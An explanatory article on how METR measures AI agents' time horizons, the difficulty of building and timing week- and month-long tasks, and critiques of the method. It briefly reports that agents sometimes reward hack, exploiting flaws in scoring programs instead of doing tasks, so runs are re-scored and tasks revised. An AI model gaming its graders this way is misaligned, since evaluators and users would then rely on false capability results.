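# Measuring whether AI agents can do tasks that take people weeks or months

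## How an agent's time horizon is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and work through many steps without a person's help. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the first horizons in March 2025 and has added newer models since. Hours of skilled work are easier to understand than a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). A score of 60% means little to anyone who has not seen the problems, and once strong models score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer separate them. The time horizon scale covers both GPT-2, which in 2019 managed tasks of about two seconds, and current agents, which manage tasks that would take a person more than a working day.

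That growth has made the measurement harder. To show that an agent completes month-long tasks half the time, researchers have to write month-long tasks, find out how long they take people, and judge the results. So far, METR has applied its method mostly to tasks that take minutes or hours. In this method, researchers first collect a set of tasks, called the task suite. They time skilled people on the tasks and run the agent several times on each one. Then they fit a curve relating the agent's success to the length of the task, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

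### Tasks, people and runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, which METR now calls TH1. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours. A 56-minute example asks for a script that converts data files from one format to another, and the agent must infer the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour one asks for code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, added seven tasks of eight hours each. The remaining 66 tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds,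 such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too weak for anything longer, and without them the measurements could not have gone back to 2019.

All 170 tasks use automatic scoring, meaning that a program grades the result.

A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person, called a baseliner. For HCAST and RE-Bench, the baseliners were contractors with an average of about five years of experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and on HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. SWAA needed finer timing, so METR's own staff did those tasks in a web app built for the purpose. In total, TH1 uses more than 800 baselines and 2,529 hours of work.

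A task's timed length is the geometric mean of its successful baseline times. Two successful attempts of two and eight hours therefore give a length of four hours, where an ordinary average would give five. Kwa and colleagues chose this mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted the models' results better. The calculation excludes failed attempts, which matters most for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baselines succeed. RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed length of eight hours, because everyone got eight hours to work on them, and the threshold for an agent's success is the average score that people reached in about that time. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable baselines, researchers estimated the length.

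Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times on every task. By 2026 METR was doing six runs per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. This adds up to roughly 1,000 runs or more per agent, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is set at human level, which for HCAST is the target score the baseliners aimed for. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and they re-score such runs. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

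### The curve

The baselines supply a length for every task and the runs supply a list of successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues connect the two with a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a number:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task, t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, β is the slope of the curve and e is about 2.718. The regression finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, form a family. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so that one large family cannot dominate the result.

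When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half, which is why h is the horizon. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−β). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, uses this base-2 form.

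A hypothetical agent with a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has even odds of success on a 12-hour task. Each doubling of task length multiplies those odds by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. A 48-hour task is two doublings longer, so the odds fall to 0.30, a success rate of about 23%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, which the agent reaches on tasks that are shorter by ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings. Halving 12 hours 2.3 times gives an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours.

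The 80% horizon here is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The slope is invented, but this ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The curve is rather flat. If it kept its shape out to a work-month of 167 hours, the 12-hour agent would still succeed about 9% of the time, so an occasional success on a very long task is weak evidence of a very long horizon.

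When Kwa and colleagues averaged success over all their models, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this strong relationship varies with task length. METR's formula assumes a straight line in log time, but they refitted the data with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. If so, going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no prior reason for longer tasks to stay near the line, which is a serious objection to extending the curve from hours to months without new data.

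An agent that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length could solve every task in half of its runs, or always solve half of the tasks and never the others. According to METR, the truth is in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern across the whole data set. In 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated runs were independent. Repeating a task many times therefore adds little information. A precise horizon needs more tasks, which are expensive near the top of the range.

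### The larger suite of January 2026

By late 2025 the best models were solving most of TH1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a revised suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and changed the wording or the length of 53 others, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Baseliners had timed only 5 of those 31, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

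The revision shows how much a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. Since 2023, theLLM horizon doubling time for the best models is now estimated at 131 days, down from 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

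### What a horizon does not tell

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they solve, partly because they can often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error.

An agent can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon, so the horizon is not a limit. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the original paper and completed several tasks of more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI republishes the figures, at one point wrongly describes the measure in terms of "the longest task that the model can complete", though it then sets out the method correctly.

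A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. The tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. The baseliners were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues tested how this affects the measured times by giving contractors a few real issues from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The sample was tiny, and the gap might well shrink on a task of several weeks, because a newcomer would have time to learn the code. Still, the comparison suggests that a task rated at eight hours on METR's scale can take an experienced employee far less than a day.

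The tasks are also fairly tidy. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the surroundings change while the agent works. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After accounting for task length, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Agents improved at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks, which is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work, but no task in the suite scored above 8.

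### How fast horizons have grown

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In March 2025 it was about an hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On TH1.1, o3 reached two hours, GPT-5 about three and a half, and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025, a little over five. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

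METR responded with TH2, a new suite of much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Gains continue on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, an open-ended task, its staff judged none of the results useful.

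The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. If a suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together and the growth rate barely changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human completion times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

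A 40-hour work-week is less than two doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and a work-month is less than four. Kwa and colleagues chose the month as a landmark in 2025, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up the background to a job as they do. But they point out that establishing a horizon of a given length requires many tasks of about that length which the agent completes about half the time. The tasks behind the first horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the longest in TH1.1 take about 30 hours. An agent that can do a month's work would solve nearly all of them, and its measured horizon would then depend on the shape of the curve at lengths where the suite has no tasks.

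## What makes a task a week or a month long

A month-long task is one coherent piece of work that does not divide into independent parts and takes one skilled person about 167 working hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. A week-long task is the same kind of work at about 40 hours. METR's early public task list on GitHub used the "month-long" label more loosely. Its only task in that class had an estimated length of 83 hours, which is about two weeks by the definition used here.

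Kwa and colleagues took the one-month horizon partly from the researcher Richard Ngo. In 2023 Ngo defined a "1-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month of working hours for the same task. Ngo wrote that such an AI would be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A one-month horizon on software tasks is a much narrower achievement. Whether an agent has reached it depends on which hours are counted and who works them.

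### Which hours count

A calendar month has about 730 hours, most of which are not working hours. Using all 730 as the target for a month-long task would set the target 4.4 times too high. That error equals a little over two doublings of the horizon, or about nine months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated on TH1.1.

Time spent waiting does not count either. If a study lasts a month because an experiment runs for weeks, but the researcher spends only 20 hours setting it up and analysing the results, it is a 20-hour task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) counted time this way. Participants had eight hours of "active human time" to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 active hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. However,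 counting only active hours understates how much planning matters when results are slow to arrive, since a careless experiment can waste three days if each result takes that long.

Team projects are harder to convert into hours of work for one person. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note by Thomas Kwa for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. Ten engineers who work for a month put in 1,670 hours, but one engineer working alone might need fewer hours without meetings or handovers, or more without the others' specialities. Kwa also points out that most months-long tasks involve collaboration, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. A self-contained month-long task would take 167 hours of work without a colleague, which is unusual in most jobs. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon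 could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none, because METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction.

Nor does the agent's own running time count: a month-long task that an agent finishes in an afternoon is still a month-long task.

### The splitting test

To judge how long a task is, METR asks whether many people could divide up the work and do the pieces at the same time. People could divide up 1,000 one-hour maths problems this way, so METR counts these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It treats finding a few facts in ten million words of text the same way. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

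Without this test, anyone could produce a month-long task by bundling short ones, such as 167 one-hour problems. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems, with independent errors, would get all 167 right in only 19% of attempts. It would usually fail the "month-long task", even though on average it would do more than 165 of the 167 hours of work correctly. The bundle measures how reliable the agent is on one-hour problems, which is worth knowing, but not whether it can do longer tasks.

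Rewriting a large program from its documentation, one possible source of long tasks, is a less clear case. METR's wording is that a task can't be "trivially split", and whether a rewrite can be depends on the program. A library of 500 unrelated functions splits trivially, because 500 programmers could each write one. A database can't be split this way, because how it stores data limits how it can search them, and a bad early choice may become apparent only weeks later. Several engineers could still share the work, but someone would have to design how the parts fit together and then fix the places where they don't. The database is therefore one long task, though it probably contains some short, separable ones.

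How long copying a piece of software takes also depends on how much of the original the copy must reproduce. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) study whether organisations will use coding agents to build software that they now buy. They note that a customer who only crops pictures and removes backgrounds can replace a professional image editor without matching every feature. They also describe a project called Craft, which produced 12 application repositories in 12 days of public development, though nobody has verified that these early versions are complete or reliable. Even if the applications were finished, the 12 days would not show how long a person would take to build them, because the figure is calendar time. Measuring that would require setting a standard of completeness and then finding out how long a skilled person needs to meet it.

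### The newcomer's month and the owner's week

Under METR's low-context convention, a project that would take a newcomer a month and its owner a week is a month-long task. METR describes its two-hour tasks as ones that a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't already know the project could complete in two hours. This keeps the comparison fair, since the agent also starts with only the instructions.

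The convention specifies the context people have but not their skill. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein says METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise, because it would be useless to time random people who would never do such work in real life. The choice of people still affects the result. In Rein's example, a short script for processing a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes to write and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. ErnestScribbler worries that if the more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks, the standard of comparison would change with task difficulty, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

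Context becomes more important as tasks get longer. Instructions for a one-hour task can contain everything the worker needs, but a month of real work draws on past conversations, unwritten habits and a code base that no set of instructions could cover. In the small test described earlier, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's code. On a large project, the ratio would depend on whether newcomers spend the extra time once, learning the code, or are slower throughout. For example, an issue might take the owner eight hours and a newcomer 40. If the newcomer spends the additional 32 hours learning the code and only has to do so once, a project that takes the owner 130 hours will take the newcomer 162, about a work-month. If the newcomer takes five times as long throughout, the project will take 650 hours, almost four work-months. The first assumption seems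 more realistic for a single project, but Kwa and colleagues timed only a few separate issues, so we can't tell from their data which is right.

People also learn the project as they work on a long task. Kwa and colleagues cite a figure that onboarding takes from a few weeks to more than a year. By the last week of a month-long task, the baseliner knows the project well. An agent that completes the same task must also learn the project and retain that knowledge over weeks of work, which METR's self-contained tasks of a few hours barely test. For an employer, an agent with a one-month horizon is therefore comparable to a new hire in the first month. Someone who already knows the project well might do the same work in about a week.

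### Does human time still track difficulty for AI?

These rules fix how long a task is for people, but that length is informative about AI only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. There are good reasons to doubt that this always holds. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, pointed out that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, about as long as solving a simple differential equation takes people who know how, though the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. AI systems already solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, and still fail at simple errands. Rein thinks length is closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to something like agency. Rein acknowledged that this is speculative and that some of METR's tasks depend more on expertise than on a long chain of steps. One such task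 is to attack a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, which mostly requires knowing the literature.

Outside METR's own suite, the evidence that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents is mixed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer work and groups the tasks by estimated human time. Of the tasks longer than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, against 57% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44% of those below 30 minutes. Many tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents because of what they have to see and click. Agents took more steps on the longer tasks, which fits Rein's intuition. METR's note by Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. It also mentions an OpenAI result that Kwa cannot explain. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the models' success did not correlate with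 the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours in it. A month-long project is likely to mix several kinds of work, so hours alone may predict success less well there than on METR's coding tasks.

For those coding tasks, Nguyen and Fithian have made the most careful check. They used the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Their method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In simplified form, the model is:

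log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here p is the chance that an AI succeeds on a task, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a slope that all the AIs share. A task that weak AIs solve gets a low θ, however long it took people. The function f converts human time t into difficulty. The family effect captures what similar tasks have in common, and the task effect captures what is specific to one task. METR's fit uses a straight line for f, while Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never falls.

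This spline produces the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes in an otherwise nearly straight curve. To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their model was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two fits nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch hardly affects current horizons. However, Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given, and most of those above eight hours are estimates, so the straight part of the curve is least certain where task lengths come closest to a month.

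An AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which f equals α/β. The flatter f is around that point, the further a given gain in ability moves the horizon. This matters beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks to show the shape of f. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes covers almost four doublings of task length, while the gap between 30 hours and a work-month is only two and a half. A similar flat stretch could cover the whole gap, and agents would then go from just under a work-week to a work-month with little improvement in ability. If f turned steep instead, horizons would stall at a few days while agents kept getting better.

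An agent that can plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes over three days may need few new skills to continue for a month. In its note, METR makes the related point that an AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, so at some stage horizons should grow faster than exponentially. But longer projects also involve more context and more decisions about what to do in the first place, so they may require new skills. Rein told AXRP that one METR colleague wouldn't call any of the existing tasks messy, because the instructions specify what to do and a program scores the result.

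The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a collection of maths problems for programmers to compare METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of a similar order of magnitude, but their predictions for month-long tasks would differ greatly. For the hypothetical agent with a 12-hour horizon, METR's curve gave a success rate of about 9% on a month-long task of 167 hours. If success instead halves with every additional 12 hours, the rate is about 1 in 15,000.

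A few month-long tasks would not be enough to choose between these curves, because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that ignoring the variation in difficulty overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's plots could reveal a bend beyond 30 hours only after someone has run agents on many tasks longer than that.

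## The cost of timing people on long tasks

Before researchers can test agents on tasks of 40 or 167 hours, they have to know that the tasks take people that long. The direct way to find out is to hire skilled people and time them, but METR (2026) had done this for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1.

### Working out the bill

Getting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, more than the 2,529 hours that went into all of TH1. An early METR advertisement for baseliners, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. By 2026, METR was offering $200 to $350 an hour. At those rates, 3,200 hours would cost $640,000 to $1.12 million, and recruiting people and checking their work could easily take the total past $1 million.

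For month-long tasks, the same 100 attempts take 16,700 hours and cost $3.3 million to $5.8 million. Total wages rise in proportion to task length, so each time the horizon doubles, timing people on tasks that long costs twice as much.

These sums assume that every attempt succeeds. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, or 51%. At that rate, an evaluator pays for about 95 failures for every 100 successes. The cost of these failures depends on how long people keep trying.

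| 100 successful baselines | Hours of work | At $200 an hour | At $350 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-hour tasks, no failures | 3,200 | $0.6 million | $1.1 million |
| 167-hour tasks, no failures | 16,700 | $3.3 million | $5.8 million |
| 167-hour tasks, 95 failures of half the length | 24,600 | $4.9 million | $8.6 million |
| 167-hour tasks, 95 failures of full length | 32,600 | $6.5 million | $11.4 million |

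An evaluator who paid for two attempts per task would save money but have no human time for some tasks. If each attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, about 13 of the 50 tasks would get two human times, 25 would get one and 12 would get none. In practice failures cluster on the hardest tasks, so even more tasks would get none. METR typically collected about four attempts per task in TH1.1, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and still had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, partly because too few people succeeded.

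TH1's shortest tasks, the SWAA steps, took seconds, so nearly all of its 2,529 hours went into the 558 longer baselines, at about 4.5 hours each. The same hours would cover only 15 attempts at month-long tasks. At a 51% success rate, seven or eight of these would succeed, enough to time about four tasks with two people each.

### What a failed attempt means

People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, or 95%, against 51% on longer tasks. Some of that drop is due to lack of skill, and some to their working conditions. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the people being timed could drop a task when they were stuck and had an incentive to do so, and most of them effectively had to stop at eight hours. METR averaged only the times from successful attempts.

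This procedure makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose a typical qualified person finishes a task in 12 hours, and people's times typically vary by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so about two thirds of them need between 5 and 28 hours. If everyone must stop at eight hours, only the fastest 31% finish, and the geometric mean of their times is about 4.7 hours. The task would then enter the suite at well under half its real length, and an agent that solved it would get too little credit.

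ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense, because a person who works on a task for eight hours without finishing needs more than eight hours to complete it.

Month-long baselines would need a long time limit to avoid the same problem, which would be expensive. Even with a limit of 334 hours, twice the intended length, about 20% of qualified people would run out of time if their completion times typically differed by a factor of 2.3. The rest would average 124 hours on a task whose typical time is 167. Treating each unfinished attempt as a lower bound can correct for this, but only if people stop because time is up, not because they can see they are doing badly. With a long limit, failures may also last longer than successes. If all 95 failures ran to 334 hours, the bill would reach $9.7 million to $17 million.

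Researchers disagree about whether human failures should count in the comparison with AI. METR has mostly played down its human success rates because it believes the baseliners had too little incentive to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human data make a better standard than a fixed 50% success rate. It proposes measuring the longest tasks on which an AI is more reliable than the baseliners. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

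The argument is somewhat persuasive, because an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time might do no worse than the people an evaluator could hire. But an AI doesn't get bored or take a better-paid job. If people fail because the contract gave them little reason to continue, a larger completion bonus could move the crossing point without any change in ability. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI is improving.

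### Finding people for a month

In its advertisement for baseliners, METR asked applicants to complete a sample task but did not require credentials. It expected baseliners to work at least 16 hours before the end of January, at times they chose. A working engineer can fit 16 hours into a few evenings and weekends, but a month-long task would take almost 17 weeks at ten hours a week. The baseliner would forget parts of the code between sessions, and the time spent relearning them would count towards the length of the task.

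The alternative is to work on the task full-time for a month. Most good engineers have jobs and can't easily take a month off, whatever the hourly rate. An evaluator could look for freelancers or people between jobs, but they may be faster or slower than the employees the evaluator wants to compare the agent with. If each person does one task, getting 100 successes at the old success rate would require about 195 people and more than 16 working years in total.

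The people timed on these tasks, called baseliners, can't all come from one general pool. Speeding up code for a graphics processor requires someone who knows that kind of programming, while a cybersecurity task requires a different specialist. Under METR's low-context convention, a baseliner must also be new to the project, so no one can attempt the same task twice. One person could do several different tasks, but each would take another month.

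Some baseliners who start a task will leave before finishing it. If one in ten left each week, for example, about 64% would remain at the end of a work-month. The evaluator would have paid the others for part of the month without getting a completion time from them. People making slow progress are also more likely to leave, so the remaining times are again too short.

High pay alone doesn't keep people working at a normal pace. At $200 an hour, a baseliner who takes 167 hours instead of 120 earns $9,400 more. A fixed fee removes that reward for slowness, but if only half the attempts succeed and failures earn nothing, few people would risk a month's income. METR's mixture of hourly pay and bonuses for success and speed is a reasonable compromise on tasks of a few hours. On a month-long task, a speed bonus may be too far off to motivate people in the first week, and someone who has fallen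 behind by the third week has little hope of earning it. Bonuses for intermediate goals would help, but they would also show the baseliner how to divide up the work, and working that out is part of what makes a long task difficult.

Lower pay would change who takes part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR study of how much AI tools speed up software developers. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the researchers believe this affected which developers joined. The study was not designed to time tasks for a time-horizon estimate, but anyone who recruits baseliners at lower pay would face the same problem.

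### Working without AI

A baseline is supposed to measure a person's work without AI. METR told baseliners to connect to its server and let them use any compatible tools except AI assistants (such as ChatGPT), Wolfram Alpha (a calculation service) and online services that require an account. They could search the web, including Google and programming forums, even when a task's own instructions forbade internet use.

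The line between ordinary tools and AI help has become harder to draw, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results and code editors come with AI built in. METR watched its baseliners closely, which is practical for a task that takes an afternoon. On a month-long task, a reviewer who played back recordings at four times normal speed would need about 42 hours to check a single attempt. Without such checks, a baseliner with a bonus at stake would have a strong incentive to let an AI do some of the work.

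Many engineers no longer want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues saw a significant increase in developers who declined to take part in their study for this reason. They think those developers probably included many who benefit most from AI, and that the study therefore understated the speed-up. A month-long baseline is more demanding because the baseliner has to give up AI for the whole project.

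People who agree to work without AI may also be out of practice. An engineer who has used AI every day for two years will probably be slower without it than a similar engineer was in 2022. The same tasks would then take people longer today than a few years ago, and an agent that solved them would be assigned a longer time horizon without being more capable. The size of this effect is unclear. Competitive programmers still practise without AI, so they might be easier to recruit, but solving contest problems is different from building and maintaining a large piece of software.

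If baseliners use AI, as people now do at work, the measured length of a task depends on the model. In METR's eight-hour pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If the same ratio held on a longer project, one that took 167 hours with the older model would take about 93 with the newer one. Measured task lengths would shrink with every release, so old and new time horizons would no longer be comparable. Becker and colleagues also found their time records unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once, since such a developer may be working on two tasks in the same hour.

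### How many people a task needs

Two baselines per task may sound like too few. Whether they are depends on what the evaluator wants to know. ErnestScribbler's analysis puts the spread between people at a factor of about 2.3, meaning that a typical person's time on a task is 2.3 times longer or shorter than the average. Averaging over n people reduces the error to

error factor = 2.3^(1/√n)

if the attempts are independent. With one person, the task's length is typically off by a factor of 2.3. With two people the factor is 1.8, and with four it is 1.5. To bring the error down to a factor of 1.2, an evaluator would need about 21 successful attempts. For a single month-long task, that would cost $700,000 to $1.2 million even if nobody failed.

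So it is hard to establish that a particular task takes a month. If two people average 167 hours on it, the typical error still gives a range of about 93 to 300 hours, or just over two work-weeks to almost two work-months.

Estimating a horizon is less demanding, because it depends on many tasks. Some tasks' estimated lengths will be too long and others too short, and these errors tend to cancel. With 50 tasks and two different people on each, the average length across the suite would be off by only about 9%. For a fixed number of baselines, timing more tasks with fewer people each is better. One successful baseline on each of 100 tasks averages out differences between people as well as four on each of 25 tasks, and gives far more information about the agent. But with one person per task, nobody can tell an unusually hard task from an unusually slow baseliner, and someone has to write the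 extra tasks.

Random errors in human times still flatten the fitted curve, because they mix shorter and longer tasks together. This changes the 50% horizon little as long as it lies well inside the range of task lengths, but it tends to make the 80% horizon too short. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals of METR's horizons widened by 14%. This modest increase suggests that more baselines per task would not have made the existing horizons much more precise.

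Using more tasks doesn't cancel errors that all go in the same direction. Every task will look too long if all the baseliners are out of practice at working without AI, or too short if the slowest people always give up. Because few people are qualified, the same ones may also do many of the baselines. Suppose ten people do all 100, and they differ only in that some are faster at everything. The evaluator then effectively has a sample of ten, not a hundred, and the average length is off by about 30% instead of 9%. Kwa and colleagues tested how noisy baselines affect their forecasts by multiplying each task's length by a random factor, but they drew these factors independently for each task, so the test can't detect a bias that all the tasks share.

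### Three formal baselines

Kinniment and colleagues had formal baselines for only three of METR's longer tasks of November 2026, and those three were relatively easy to verify. The lengths of the other tasks had to be estimated.

Tasks that are easy to verify are a sensible place to start. If a program can confirm that the work is finished, the baseliner knows when to stop and the evaluator knows which times to count. But these tasks are a poor sample of long work in general. When success is a matter of judgment, one baseliner may spend an extra week on improvements that another considers unnecessary, so completion times probably vary more between people than on tasks with a clear test.

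Three tasks are also too few to check the whole scale. Even if two people completed each task and there were no shared bias, the tasks' average length would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4. That would be precise enough to detect a large error, such as estimates that were five times too high, but not an error of 30%.

### Is the bill really too large?

These sums are small compared with the billions of dollars a year that the largest AI companies spend on computing. Even the $17 million case would be less than 1% of that. An evaluator also has to pay for a task's human times only once, and can then use them for every later model until the task becomes too easy for agents.

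Cost is an obstacle for an independent evaluator. METR sought about $5 million for each of its main workstreams in 2026, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). One set of 100 month-long baselines could cost that much or more than twice as much, leaving nothing for writing the tasks or running the agents. A grant, or a payment from the AI companies, could cover the cost, and this would be a reasonable use of the money because so many decisions depend on time horizons.

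More money would only partly solve the other problems. Higher pay would persuade more people to take a month off, and completion bonuses would keep more of them working to the end. But a company with a large budget would still need nearly 200 specialists who were willing and able to work for a month without AI. Its own engineers have the right skills, but they are among the people most used to working with AI, and the company would have an interest in the result. Hiring more people also does little to shorten the wait. An evaluator can run many attempts at the same time, and the fastest baseliners might finish within two or three weeks, but a typical one would need about a month of full-time work and the slower ones two months or more. The evaluator has to wait for the slower results because the early ones alone would make the tasks look too short.

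## Estimating task length when nobody has been timed

An evaluator who can't find people to spend a month on each task, or can't wait for them to finish, has to estimate how long the tasks take. METR has always done this for some of its tasks, especially the long ones. In TH1, METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks (12%) and had timed people on only six of the 14 tasks that take eight hours or more. In TH1.1, it estimated the lengths of 29% of all tasks and 84% of the long ones. Kinniment and colleagues relied on estimates for all but three of their longer tasks.

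Alexander Barry, who analysed these data for METR, is surprised that critics rarely discuss the untimed tasks. Barry considers them one of the method's most straightforward limitations and thinks this limitation matters more as tasks get longer.

### Asking an expert

A METR researcher reads the task, sometimes consults a specialist, and estimates how many hours it would take. Failed baselines narrow the range a little. If three people gave up after eight hours, the task probably takes more than eight, but it could take 12 or 100.

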